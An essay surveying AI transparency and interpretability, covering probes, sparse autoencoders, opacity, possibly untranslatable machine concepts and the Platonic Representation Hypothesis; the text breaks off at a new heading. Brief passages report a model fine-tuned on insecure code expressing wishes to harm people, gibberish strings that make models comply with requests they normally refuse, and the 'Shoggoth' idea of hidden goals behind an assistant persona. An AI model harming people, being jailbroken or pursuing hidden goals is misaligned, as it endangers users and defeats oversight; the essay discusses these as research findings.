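# Can transparency requirements built on human concepts work for machines that may not think like people?

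## What transparency asks for and what it assumes

When people ask for an artificial intelligence (AI) system to be transparent, they are asking for the information they need to judge it, use it or contest what it does. A patient may want to know why a program flagged her scan, and a regulator may want to know whose scans the developer trained it on. Public bodies ask for transparency more readily than they define it. In 2019 the European Commission's expert group on AI named transparency as one of seven key requirements but, as Andrada, Clowes and Smart point out in *Varieties of Transparency*, gave no further definition. Some philosophers of technology use the word in nearly the opposite sense, to describe a tool so easy to use that its user stops noticing it.

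People demanded transparency from committees and companies long before AI existed. Today's most capable AI systems have difficulty meeting that demand because nobody writes down the rules they work by.

### Systems that nobody wrote

Someone who builds a spam filter by hand writes rules ("if the message contains this phrase, move it to the junk folder"), and anyone who can read the code can find the rule that caught a given message. A neural network is a very long chain of simple arithmetic, with no such rules written in it. Its basic unit comes from the perceptron of 1958, which Creel describes in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*. A few inputs, each either on or off, feed one output "neuron", which takes their weighted sum and returns one if the sum passes a threshold and zero if it doesn't. Modern networks stack many layers of such units, and a large language model has billions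 of weights.

No one picks those weights. They start as random numbers. A training program feeds the network an example, such as a photograph or a passage of text with the next word hidden, and compares the output with the right answer. It then works out which small change to each weight would have reduced the error, makes those changes, and repeats the process an enormous number of times. Engineers choose only the examples, the layout of the network and the measure of error. People specify how models learn but not what they learn, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attempts to find out what models have learned.

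Networks learn distinctions that no one put in. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, discusses a network that researchers trained to sort photographs of places. The labels were names of places such as "airfield" and "hangar", yet part of the network came to respond to aeroplanes. This is a concept in the thin sense of a distinction that a mind or a model draws repeatedly and uses in reasoning or action. This definition does not require consciousness. A machine concept is a distinction that a model represents and uses, whether or not people have it.

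### Looking inside

Interpretability research tries to make a trained model's internal processing understandable to people. Researchers start with activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes an input. Activations differ with every input, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed once training ends. Anyone with access to the model can print out its activations, but they are thousands of unlabelled numbers per layer. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns in the activations that they treat as single units of representation.

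Researchers commonly make the idea of a feature exact by treating it as a direction. The activations at one layer form a list *a*, and the direction is another list *v* of the same length. Multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the products gives a score, *v·a*. If the score goes up and down with some property of the input, such as how positive a film review is, then *v* is a candidate feature for that property. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several rival uses of the word "feature" and traces them to real disagreement about the right level at which to analyse a network. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) complain instead that "feature" sometimes means the pattern inside the model and sometimes the thing in the world that the pattern stands for. They borrow a distinction from philosophy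 and call the pattern the vehicle and the thing it represents the content. The distinction is useful because a researcher can locate a pattern exactly and still be wrong about what it represents.

Researchers can't simply read a network one neuron at a time, because single neurons often respond to unrelated things. Räz mentions one that responded to both cats and cars. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving the features directions that are almost at right angles to one another, so that they interfere only a little.

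One of the two main ways researchers find features is to train a probe, a small classifier that detects a chosen property from the model's activations. They might run sentences in the past and present tense through the model and test whether the probe can use the activations alone to distinguish the tenses. If it can, the activations contain information about tense. But a probe finds only what researchers thought to look for, and the model may carry information that it never uses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists reliably distinguishing causal features from merely correlated ones as a problem that is still unsolved.

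A sparse autoencoder works without a list of properties drawn up in advance. It is a second, smaller network, which researchers train to rewrite each set of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

*a* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each *d* is a direction, and each *f* is the strength with which that direction is present. The dictionary has more entries than the layer has neurons, and training rewards the autoencoder for reconstructing the activations accurately while keeping nearly every *f* at zero. A person or another language model then looks at the inputs on which an entry is strong and proposes a name for it. The dictionary is therefore learned from the model's own activations, but the names are guesses in human vocabulary. Some patterns don't suggest a name. Räz reports this for a related technique, which generates the image that most strongly activates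 a chosen part of a network. Many of these images have a fairly clear meaning, but some are mixtures and others have no discernible meaning.

Researchers can test all such guesses by intervening, which means deliberately changing part of a model's activations to see what that part causes. If an entry is named "past tense", they can set its strength to zero and see whether the model starts getting its verbs wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, says that probes, heat maps over the input and rationales in words can all be useful clues, but that an account of a mechanism has to predict what happens on new examples and hold up under interventions.

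### Where opacity comes from

A system is opaque to a person who does not know or cannot follow its relevant workings, so the same system can be opaque to one person and clear to another. In a 2016 article that much of the later literature builds on, Jenna Burrell separated three sources of opacity. The owner may keep the workings secret, the person may lack the expertise to read what the owner discloses, or the scale and form of the computation may prevent even an expert with full access from following it. Disclosure addresses secrecy, and training or a hired specialist addresses lack of expertise, but neither does much about the third source. In a passage that Creel quotes, Burrell attributes this source to a mismatch between optimisation in a very large number of dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning".

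Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider faced this kind of opacity in their own tools. Their detectors register some 600 million particle collisions a second, and software keeps about 100 of them. Creel reports that when a working group considered using deep learning to choose which collisions to keep, some colleagues called the change "a nightmare" because no one could reconstruct why the software kept one event and threw away another. The physicists faced this problem even though they had plenty of expertise and no one was keeping the software secret from them.

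Most philosophers start from Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity, which Beisbart (2021) examines in *Opacity thought through*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes that knowledge impossible, and some make a similar claim about machine concepts, that people could never grasp some of them. Beisbart objects to the phrase "relevant elements" because whether a process counts as opaque depends on how it is divided. If we divide a climate simulation into a few large steps, a scientist can know them all, so the simulation isn't opaque. If we divide it into single additions, no one can know them all, but it is doubtful that each addition is relevant. He instead treats opacity as a matter of degree, so that a method is more opaque the harder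 it is for people to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

That version fits neural networks better. Creel points out that someone could trace how every neuron in a smaller network responds to a new image, and so predict the classification, but still not know why the network classified the image correctly or how much each neuron contributed.

Creel's own contribution is to split transparency by what there is to know about a computation:

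- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. A trained network usually lacks it. Its makers know the algorithm that did the training, but not the one that the training produced.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries the algorithm out. Cosmologists lacked it for two standard software packages, and found the coding errors only when one team ran the same model through both and compared the results.
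- Run transparency is knowledge of one particular run, with its hardware and its data. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a telescope that hangs from a balloon, and no reading of the code will reveal it.

A person can have any one of these without the others. Creel's most telling example is the risk scores that courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Some scores use the number of prior arrests, so where police arrest one racial group more often for the same conduct, the score reflects that bias. A defendant could not find the bias by studying the algorithm and the code. He would need to know how the data was collected. Total disclosure is therefore a poor target. Andrada and colleagues make the same point about audiences, since users and regulators may both ask whether a system is trustworthy but need different information to answer.

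### What counts as an explanation

Explanation differs from transparency. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, treats an explanation as both an answer to a why-question and the act of communicating that answer to someone. A system can be transparent to an engineer without anyone having explained it, and it can stay opaque even when a company supplies explanations. In Creel's example of the second case, a diagnostic program weighs hundreds or thousands of tiny factors and returns "flu" without giving reasons. A tool called LIME queries the program from outside, fits a much simpler model to its answers for similar patients, and gives the doctor the simple model's reasons. The doctor gets a human-readable account, which is a description of how or why a system did something in terms a person can follow. That account may fit the program's output without being faithful, meaning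 that it may not match the process that produced the output. The same doubt applies to a language model's chain of thought, the text it writes as working before its answer.

Miller complained that researchers in his own field relied on their intuitions about good explanations, even though philosophers and psychologists had spent decades studying how people explain things. He surveyed more than 250 of their publications and found that people ask contrastive questions. They want to know why one thing happened rather than another, even when they don't state the alternative. People also select from an event's causes, and hardly anyone expects the complete set. Most adults, for example, can tell a child why a bouncing ball comes to rest without giving the full causal history. They also fit their explanations to what they think the listener already believes. Miller adds that citing probabilities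 satisfies people less than citing causes.

He imagines a program that sorts pictures of arthropods for entomologists. When a user asks why it labelled an image a spider instead of a beetle, it answers that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. When the user asks why not an octopus, which can also have eight, it replies that it only classifies arthropods. The right answer depends on which alternative the user has in mind, even though the picture and the label stay the same.

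*Explainable AI* (2017), a companion paper, notes that a contrastive question is often easier to answer than a request for all the causes, because the answer need only cover the difference between two cases. That helps anyone who has to explain a neural network. But someone who picks one or two causes out of thousands, partly based on what the listener will accept, can give an answer that is satisfying but badly incomplete. The spider dialogue also runs smoothly because the program and the entomologist both use the concept of legs.

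### Three assumptions

Requirements to explain a trained network to the people it affects take a good deal for granted:

1. The distinctions that drive the system have human counterparts.
2. The system, or a tool that inspects it, can state those distinctions in language.
3. A person who receives the statement can judge the system from it.

Researchers are fairly open about the first assumption, that networks can be described in terms people understand. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) says this belief guides mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that looks for causal mechanisms inside networks. It also calls the work still largely qualitative and dependent on human judgement. Räz is more wary. He suggests that where people see a plane in a photograph, the network may be picking out a "shiny tube with horizontal bars", and that a researcher may never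 be able to tell the two apart from the photographs they check. People make the assumption about language whenever they name a dictionary entry or ask a model for its reasons. On the reader's judgement, *Seeing without knowing*, a critique of the transparency ideal, objects that people sometimes equate being able to see a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it.

Each assumption can fail while the other two hold. For example, Miller's arthropod program might label an animal a "spider" based on the ratio between two spacings in the pattern of light and dark along the animal's outline. No entomologist classifies animals by that ratio, but a tool could still print it as a formula, and an entomologist could measure a hundred specimens to learn how far to rely on it.

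Suppose instead that the label depends on the animal's general look, which an experienced collector recognises at a glance but has never managed to describe. She makes this distinction herself, and would understand the basis for the label if anyone could tell her what it was. But no sentence describes it, so the tool prints "eight legs", the nearest phrase available.

Or suppose the program does count legs and the tool reports this accurately. A customs clerk reads "eight legs", finds that convincing and clears the crate as spiders. He doesn't know that ticks and harvestmen also have eight legs.

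## Could a machine have concepts that people cannot grasp?

A network's distinctions can lack human counterparts in a mild or a severe way. Räz's "shiny tube with horizontal bars" is a mild case, since nobody sorts photographs by it but anyone can understand the phrase. A severe case would be a concept that no person could understand after any amount of teaching. People who worry about such concepts often call AI "alien", but they use the word in at least four senses, most of which have little to do with concepts.

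### Four meanings of "alien"

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, uses "alien" to describe a mind with an unfamiliar origin and unfamiliar abilities. Engineers produce such a mind by repeating a simple optimisation step with an enormous amount of computing power, so he thinks we can't assume that it will follow human principles or extend them to new situations as a person would. He also thinks its intelligence isn't directly comparable to ours. An AI can become very useful or very dangerous without matching people at everything, as long as it surpasses them at enough things. A machine could fit this description without having any concept that people lack. The chess computers of the 1990s had an unfamiliar origin and uneven abilities, yet their programmers could list what the machines were programmed to check on the board.

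A machine's goals could be alien too. The stock example is an AI that wants to fill the world with paperclips, a goal that people can understand even though nobody shares it. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) takes a stranger example from Marks, Lindsey and Olah. On this "Shoggoth" view, the helpful assistant is a role played by an underlying agent whose own goals might be inscrutable. Marks, Lindsey and Olah treat this as a hypothesis at one extreme of a spectrum.

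Ideas can also be alien in a much weaker sense. According to Pierucci and colleagues, Artiles and colleagues (2026) call research directions alien if they make sense but existing research communities would be unlikely to come up with them. Once someone has written such an idea down, other scientists can understand and test it like any other.

Pierucci and his colleagues are instead concerned with concepts that have no adequate human counterpart, which they call xeno-representations. Researchers might pinpoint the pattern for such a concept in a model, measure when it is active and find out what happens when they change it, and still be unable to say what distinction it represents.

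### How wide the gap might be

People may lack a concept because they have never needed it. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) gives the example of the Dutch word *gezelligheid*, a sense of warmth and cosiness, often in company. English has no single word for this, but English speakers can still learn the concept. The paper's machine example is AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself. It calls some of AlphaZero's chess concepts "alien, but learnable" because other researchers extracted concepts that were new to people and taught them to four top grandmasters.

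The gap is wider when people can state a concept but can't use the statement. Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing words may be enough to describe any concept if the description can be any length. They ask the reader to imagine doing without the word "house" and describing one every time. A description of a machine concept might run to thousands of pages. A reader could understand each sentence but couldn't hold enough of the description in mind to apply the concept to a new case.

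The widest gap is an untranslatable concept, one that a machine has but people could not grasp even with teaching and tools. The gap is narrower when a concept merely lacks a name, which a teacher and a new word can fix, or when its description is too long, in which case software or extra readers may help.

### Three diagrams of the same problem

Several authors picture the problem as two sets, one of machine concepts and one of human concepts. They include the two groups above and Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They all define the sets differently, so finding an "alien" concept would mean something different for each.

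| Who draws it | How the sets lie | Which concepts are the strange ones | Where AlphaZero's chess concepts go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hewitt and colleagues | The human and machine sets overlap | Machine concepts that people don't have | Machine-only at first, shared once people learn them |
| Ayonrinde and Jaburi | The sets overlap, and a smaller alien set lies inside the machine-only part | Machine concepts that nobody can effectively translate for people | Machine-only at first, but never alien |
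| Pierucci and colleagues | The human set lies wholly inside the machine set | Machine concepts with no adequate counterpart available to people | Unclear, because "available" could mean now or ever |

Pierucci and his co-authors can draw the human set inside the machine set because their human set contains only the model's representations that people can interpret. It leaves out human concepts that the model lacks. That suits their purpose, but someone who wanted to know whether a model has any notion of, say, a fair hearing would need one of the other diagrams. Hewitt and his co-authors expect even the shared concepts to differ on close inspection, so that a machine's notion of sentiment is not quite ours. Taken literally, this means the two sets have no concepts in common.

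Pierucci and colleagues' examples are also looser than their definition. The first of their imaginary xeno-representations, the "echoid", makes words far apart in a text more likely to share some feature of spelling, and they say that human terms can describe it completely. If an echoid counts, researchers could find many xeno-representations without finding anything that people cannot grasp.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that alien concepts threaten interpretability only to the extent that they are present in a model and important to what it computes. A model might contain thousands of untranslatable concepts that don't affect anything people care about.

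### The argument from counting

Is there any reason to think that untranslatable concepts exist? Pierucci and colleagues offer a mathematical argument that there are more possible distinctions inside a model than there are descriptions. It goes like this:

1. At a given point in its processing, a network is in some state, which is the list of its activations there. Call the set of all possible states *Z*.
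2. A property is any subset of *Z*. "The states in which the refusal feature is strong" is one property, and an arbitrary handful of states is another.
3. A description is a finite string of symbols, in ordinary language, mathematics or computer code. We could put all such strings in one endless list, so there are no more describable properties than there are whole numbers.
4. *Z* is infinite, because activations can take any value on a continuous scale.
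5. No list can contain every subset of an infinite set, as Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century. Suppose someone claims to have a complete list of properties, *P*₁, *P*₂, *P*₃ and so on. Pick a different state for each one, *z*₁, *z*₂, *z*₃. Now define a new property that *z*₁ has exactly when it lacks *P*₁, that *z*₂ has exactly when it lacks *P*₂, and so on down the list. The new property disagrees with every entry somewhere, so it isn't on the list.
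6. Therefore some properties of the model's states have no finite description.

The mathematics is sound, but the fourth premise is false of any real computer, which stores each activation in a fixed number of bits and so has only finitely many states. Pierucci and his co-authors accept this. With *N* states there are 2^*N* properties, and anyone could in principle describe each one by listing the states that have it, but there are too few short descriptions to cover them all.

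Even a very small network has far more properties than short texts can name. Ten units that are each on or off have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. A property includes or excludes each state, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ properties, or about 10³⁰⁸. An alphabet of 100 characters allows about 10²⁰⁰ texts of up to 100 characters. Even if every text named a different property, only about one property in 10¹⁰⁸ would have a name.

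The shortage of descriptions disappears if we allow texts of 155 characters, which can encode all 1,024 yes-or-no answers for any property of this small network. But for a network with a hundred on/off units, the table of answers would have about 10³⁰ entries, and most properties have no description much shorter than the table. So most properties of a realistic network would take too long for anyone to write down.

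### What a network can actually use

None of this shows that a trained network uses any of those properties. Suppose we connect the ten units to a single perceptron. Across all possible weights, it can draw fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ distinctions, or about 10³⁰, which is a tiny share of the 10³⁰⁸ properties. Each of these distinctions also has a short description, because ten weights and a threshold are enough to specify it, and we can always choose whole numbers that fit within 100 characters.

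Larger networks can draw far more complicated distinctions, but they need more weights, and the weights are themselves a description. If a model distinguishes some states from others, its code and weights specify exactly which ones. Since Pierucci and colleagues count computer code as description, no model running on a real computer can use a property that is indescribable in their sense, and they don't claim that one does. They say that most subsets of *Z* are arbitrary cuts or noise, and that we can learn only by experiment which ones a trained model uses.

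The same count applies to brains. Ten nerve cells that each fire or stay silent have 2¹⁰²⁴ possible properties, and so do ten light switches. A large number of possible properties is therefore not evidence that a machine has untranslatable concepts, because the same reasoning would attribute them to other people and to light switches.

Description is also an unreliable stand-in for understanding. A file of weights describes a network completely, but reading it doesn't help anyone understand the network. An experienced collector who recognises a spider by its general look has the concept, even though she can't describe it.

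### Better reasons to expect a gap

The way people build and train networks gives a better reason to suspect that they could have concepts people cannot grasp. Pierucci and colleagues point to theorems showing that, under suitable conditions, neural networks can approximate very broad classes of functions as closely as we like. Those conditions concern properties such as continuity, not whether people can understand the function. Training on text that people wrote should push a language model towards human categories, but it rewards good predictions whether or not anyone can make sense of the steps in between. Pierucci and colleagues add that researchers mostly find familiar concepts because those are mostly what they look for. A probe, for example, needs labels that someone has thought of. The lack of strange discoveries so far is therefore only weak evidence that networks have no strange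 concepts.

Pierucci and his co-authors also try to picture what a strange concept might be like. One example is a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, a late branch that changes a program's result, and a picture whose main object turns out to be background. "An expectation that gets revised" roughly covers these, but the model might be tracking something more exact. Another example is the point halfway between a model's representation of love and its representation of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If the two are lists of numbers *a* and *b*, the halfway point is just (*a* + *b*)/2. Pierucci and his co-authors agree that the point's existence alone is uninteresting. It matters only if the model uses it systematically, and nobody has shown that a model does.

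Some kinds of machine concept are more likely than others to differ from ours. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, a short essay on artificial general intelligence, argues that a system that has learned to recognise dogs probably won't find better features for this than the ones people use. Theoretical concepts, such as those in fundamental physics, are more likely to differ. People have replaced their own since the ancient Greeks, and a more capable system would probably replace them again. The essay also argues that new concepts will arise in specialised activities, just as people had no use for the concept of a pawn before they had chess.

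These are good reasons to expect machines to have concepts that people don't have yet, but much weaker reasons to expect concepts that people can't grasp. The essay compares the difficulty of interpreting an advanced AI to the difficulty a modern physicist would have explaining electronics to people in the year 500. Those people would have been baffled, but people with much the same brains now learn electronics at school.

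### Does the idea of an untranslatable concept make sense?

Donald Davidson thought that a wholly untranslatable way of thinking made no sense. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he asked what would distinguish it from noise. Following the logician Alfred Tarski, he held that our grasp of truth in another language depends on translation. An account of truth for German, for example, has to tell us that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white, and "snow is white" translates the German sentence. If we can't translate a language, then, we don't know what we mean by calling its sentences mostly true, so we can't use their truth to distinguish them from noise.

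He had a separate argument for cases where only part of a language resists translation. To interpret a speaker, we have to assume she is right about most things. When she says something odd, we can attribute it to an unfamiliar concept or to an unusual belief, and there may be no fact that settles which.

Thomas Nagel replied in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) with the example of people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. They can talk and know plenty about the world, but they can't understand general relativity. If one of them concluded that there was nothing to understand beyond what they could express, he would be wrong. Other beings might understand things that we can't, just as we understand things that these people can't. Nagel had made a similar point in his 1974 essay "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?", remarking that transfinite numbers would have existed even if the Black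 Death had killed everyone before Cantor discovered them.

Nagel seems right that reality may extend beyond what our concepts can describe. Davidson's argument against wholly alien conceptual schemes has little bearing on a language model that produces fluent English and might have a few odd internal features. But his question about evidence is harder to dismiss, because it is unclear what would entitle a researcher to say that an odd feature means something.

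Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three tests from Jacqueline Harding for whether a pattern of activations represents some property, *Z*. The pattern must carry information about *Z*. The model must use that information, so that removing it makes the model do worse at its task. The pattern must also be able to misrepresent *Z*, so that researchers can alter it and make the model treat an input without *Z* as one that has it. Because all three tests refer to *Z*, researchers who can't say what *Z* is can show that the pattern does something, but not that it is ever mistaken. Defining *Z* as "whatever triggers the pattern" wouldn't help, because then the pattern would always be right. A model could therefore have an untranslatable concept in the limited sense of a distinction that it repeatedly draws and uses. It is much less clear that anyone could show that the concept had a meaning.

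In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever find it plausible that sophisticated systems have contents, or meanings, that people do not or cannot express. One of their examples is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Metasemantics is the study of what makes a word or a mental state mean what it does. Many philosophers think the answer lies partly in history, so that "water" means what it does partly because of the stuff that speakers have been drinking and washing in. AlphaGo's states have a very different history from our thoughts, so they may well have different meanings. But this doesn't show that people cannot express those meanings, since people constantly learn words from others whose history they don't share.

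### The case for optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the opposite view the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence that contains explanatory knowledge, as long as that intelligence falls within a certain class of "explanatory complexity". The weak form is that people can understand most of the important behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think mechanistic interpretability needs at least the weak form, and that researchers should consider changing direction if someone refutes it.

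They give no argument for either form of the principle, and they leave others to define the complexity class. The missing definition is a serious gap because, until someone supplies it, a defender can dismiss any counterexample as outside the class. If the class contained only what people can understand, the principle would be trivially true.

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), David Deutsch argues that people can understand anything that another being can. Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory, and Deutsch thinks that people are universal explainers in a similar way. In his view, we could fall short only in speed and memory, which our tools can supply.

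The comparison with computers shows that a person with enough paper could carry out every multiplication in a neural network, but she might still not understand why the network gave its answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves stress that researchers already know everything about a network's arithmetic and still don't understand the network. To get from simulation to understanding, Deutsch needs the further claim that the difference between minds like ours and more capable ones is only quantitative. That claim implies that Nagel's nine-year-olds would eventually work out relativity, given enough notebooks and centuries, whereas Nagel's view implies that they never would.

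It is hard to see what experiment could settle whether some machine concepts are beyond people. Successfully teaching someone a particular concept would refute the claim that people cannot grasp it, but repeated failures would not prove the claim, because the teaching may have been bad. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol surprised expert players. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the move may have reflected a general concept that people do not yet understand, and nobody can currently say whether they ever will.

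### From "in principle" to "this year"

Even if the strong principle is true, it gives little assurance to an auditor with a deadline, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi attach conditions to it, including sufficient time, good and concise explanations, memory devices and cognitive tools. An auditor who works eight hours a day for 220 days a year has about 6.3 million working seconds a year. At one second per weight, a billion weights would take her about 158 years.

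No one would audit a model that way, so suppose the auditor instead has a dictionary of a million features, each with a clear and accurate name. If she needs ten minutes to check each entry, the whole dictionary will take her 95 years of work. A team of 95 could finish in a year, but each member would know only about one per cent of the entries, and a million entries form roughly 500 billion pairs that might interact. These estimates also assume that someone has already written the concise explanations. The principle implies that such explanations exist, but an auditor can't use them until someone has found them.

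It also matters which people can understand a machine's concepts. The four grandmasters who learned AlphaZero's concepts had all won world championship titles. Hewitt and colleagues say that a learner must already be close to understanding a new concept, and that chess champions had a better chance than most. An auditor could hire such an expert, but the auditor and everyone who relied on the audit would then be relying on the expert's word.

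The weak principle leaves her worse off. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that "most" could mean most of the variation in a model's behaviour. A model could meet that standard even if people understood its ordinary answers but nothing about the rare failure she came to investigate.

An auditor with a deadline cannot use a concept that would take 95 years to explain, any more than one that nobody could ever explain. A regulator could bring the first within reach by paying for more staff and better tools, but it would have to decide whether to spend the money without knowing which kind of concept it was facing.

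## How far machine and human concepts coincide

Regulators who can't tell in advance how much a model's concepts differ from human ones would at least want to know how common very different concepts are. Several researchers expect them to be rare, and the oldest of their arguments is not about neural networks.

### Why simple ideas might recur

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought that people could converse with extraterrestrials if both sides wanted to (*Communication with Alien Intelligence*, 1985). Every problem-solver has limited time, space and materials, and he believed that few simple ideas help with those limits. An intelligence that develops step by step on any planet should therefore come across the same ones, such as objects, causes, goals and numbers.

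Marvin Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow worked through the first few thousand Turing machines, the simple abstract computers that Alan Turing described in 1936. Some just stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all counted, in effect, by repeatedly making a string of symbols one longer. Minsky expected any different way of counting to turn up much later in the list, among far more complicated machines.

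Most properties of a network have no name because there are too few short descriptions, but the same shortage can help machines and people arrive at the same concepts. There are very few short sets of rules, so two searches that both start with the short ones will probably find the same things. Arithmetic is also hard to change slightly. If 139 and 145 were the same number, subtracting 139 from both would make 6 equal to 0, so 4 + 5 would have to be 3. Minsky thought such number systems had some use in abstract mathematics but were useless for keeping track of real things.

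He called his own arguments "very weak", and thought they might hold only for the early stages of a mind's evolution, while it is still concerned with survival and control of its surroundings. They also fit neural networks imperfectly, because training starts from random weights in an already enormous network rather than working through a list of possibilities in order of length.

*Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) bases a similar expectation on the physical world. A balloon contains a vast number of molecules, but someone across the room needs only a few numbers, such as the temperature and pressure, to predict nearly everything about the gas that will affect them. Wentworth's hypothesis is that most systems can be summarized this briefly, that human concepts pick out these summaries, and that many different kinds of mind will learn roughly the same ones. To test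 this, he hoped eventually to build an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that could identify the abstractions in any environment. *Natural Abstractions*, a later critique, separates the claim that minds learn similar abstractions from Wentworth's mathematics for describing them, since the claim could be true even if the mathematics is wrong.

The hypothesis is more plausible for some concepts than for others. A mind could learn what a tree is mostly from observing trees, but what people mean by fairness probably depends on human social instincts and a long history of disputes. A mind without those instincts might form different concepts from studying the same world. People who want to contest a decision about a loan or a prison sentence usually care about fairness, which is one of the concepts a machine is less likely to share.

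### What human text adds

Language models can learn human concepts more directly, because people wrote most of their training text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. A model trained only to predict text continued the story by having David write her a lukewarm reference. To predict such stories well, a model needs some representation of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know.

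Marks and his co-authors build on this with a broader account, in which a model learns to simulate many characters while it learns to predict text. Developers then reward the answers they prefer, in a later stage called post-training, which selects and refines one character, the helpful Assistant. If that is right, the concepts behind an assistant's behaviour should mostly be ones the model first learned from writing about people, fictional characters and fictional robots.

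Training a model to write insecure code can make it express a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. Marks and colleagues report that Wang and others, studying this effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025, found a feature that became more active in the affected models and strongly controlled the bad behaviour. The same feature was active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text, so the misbehaviour seems to have drawn on a concept of villainy that the model had learned from human writing. A dictionary of features that a sparse autoencoder learns before post-training usually still works afterwards, which also suggests that models keep using concepts they learned earlier.

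Marks and his co-authors are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account covers, and they discuss some that looks distinctly inhuman. Models with advanced mathematical abilities have ranked 9.11 above 9.9, and certain strings of gibberish can make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. They attribute this to limited ability and "bugs" in the underlying model, which spoil its portrayal of a human-like character. That may be right, but a model that reliably treats one string of gibberish differently from another is acting on a distinction that no person draws.

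### Whether models agree with one another

If the world leads every mind towards the same concepts, models that different teams train on different data should come to resemble each other. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that they do. Under their Platonic Representation Hypothesis, models' representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality as the models become more capable, even when one is trained only on images and another only on text.

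Two models' activations are hard to compare directly because the 500th number in one doesn't correspond to the 500th number in the other. Researchers instead compare how similar items are to one another within each model. They might give an image model 1,024 pictures and a language model the captions. For each picture, they find the ten others with the most similar activations, do the same for its caption, and count how many of the ten appear on both lists. This is a local measure, while a global measure, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole pattern of similarities among all 1,024 items at once. Huh and colleagues found that both kinds of measure showed greater agreement between more capable models.

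*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that bigger models can get higher similarity scores without being any more alike. One reason is their width, the number of activations in each layer. If we replace both models' activations with unrelated random numbers, using *n* items and *d* numbers per item, CKA is about *d*/(*n* + *d*). With 1,024 items, that is 0.2 for layers 256 numbers wide and 0.8 for layers 4,096 numbers wide. Real activations are far from random, so the effect on them is usually smaller, but wider layers still raise the score. Width hardly affects the neighbour count. Two unrelated models of any width would share about 10/1,023 of their neighbours, or one per cent.

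A second problem is that researchers often don't know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the best match. Two models with 30 layers each have 900 possible pairs, so at least one will probably seem to match well by chance.

To correct for both, Gröger and his co-authors broke the link between the pictures and the captions. They shuffled the items so that each picture went with the wrong caption, recalculated the score, including the search for the best pair of layers, and repeated this many times. They then took a threshold, *τ*, that shuffled data would exceed at most five per cent of the time, and rescaled the real score, *s*:

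calibrated score = (*s* − *τ*)/(1 − *τ*), or zero if *s* is below *τ*

A raw score of 0.82 looks impressive, for instance, but if shuffled captions can reach 0.80, the calibrated score is only 0.1.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of image and language models. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. For Procrustes distance, another global measure, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For the neighbour count, which measures local agreement, it stayed near 0.85. When they compared language models with video models, they again found that only local agreement grew with scale, and only for the larger video models.

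More capable models therefore seem increasingly alike in which things they place near each other, but not in how near they place them. Two models might both place a photograph of a spaniel among the terriers but differ in how much further away they place the wolves. Gröger and his co-authors call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains the discrepancy by ranking tests of similarity by strictness. The Platonic hypothesis is that models converge by the strictest test, but the evidence for it comes from neighbour counts, which are close to the most lenient.

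The figure of 0.85 measures how closely agreement tracks capability, not how high agreement is, so agreement can rise steadily while staying low. Huh and colleagues wondered how to interpret a neighbour score of 0.16 out of a maximum of 1. The score is well above chance, but it means that fewer than two of a picture's ten nearest neighbours are also neighbours by caption.

We also can't tell from these comparisons whether the models converge because of the world or because of their training data. Both kinds of model learn from what people chose to photograph or write. The comparisons don't include people either. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two models could converge on the same distinction without people having any adequate concept of it.

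### Whether models agree with people

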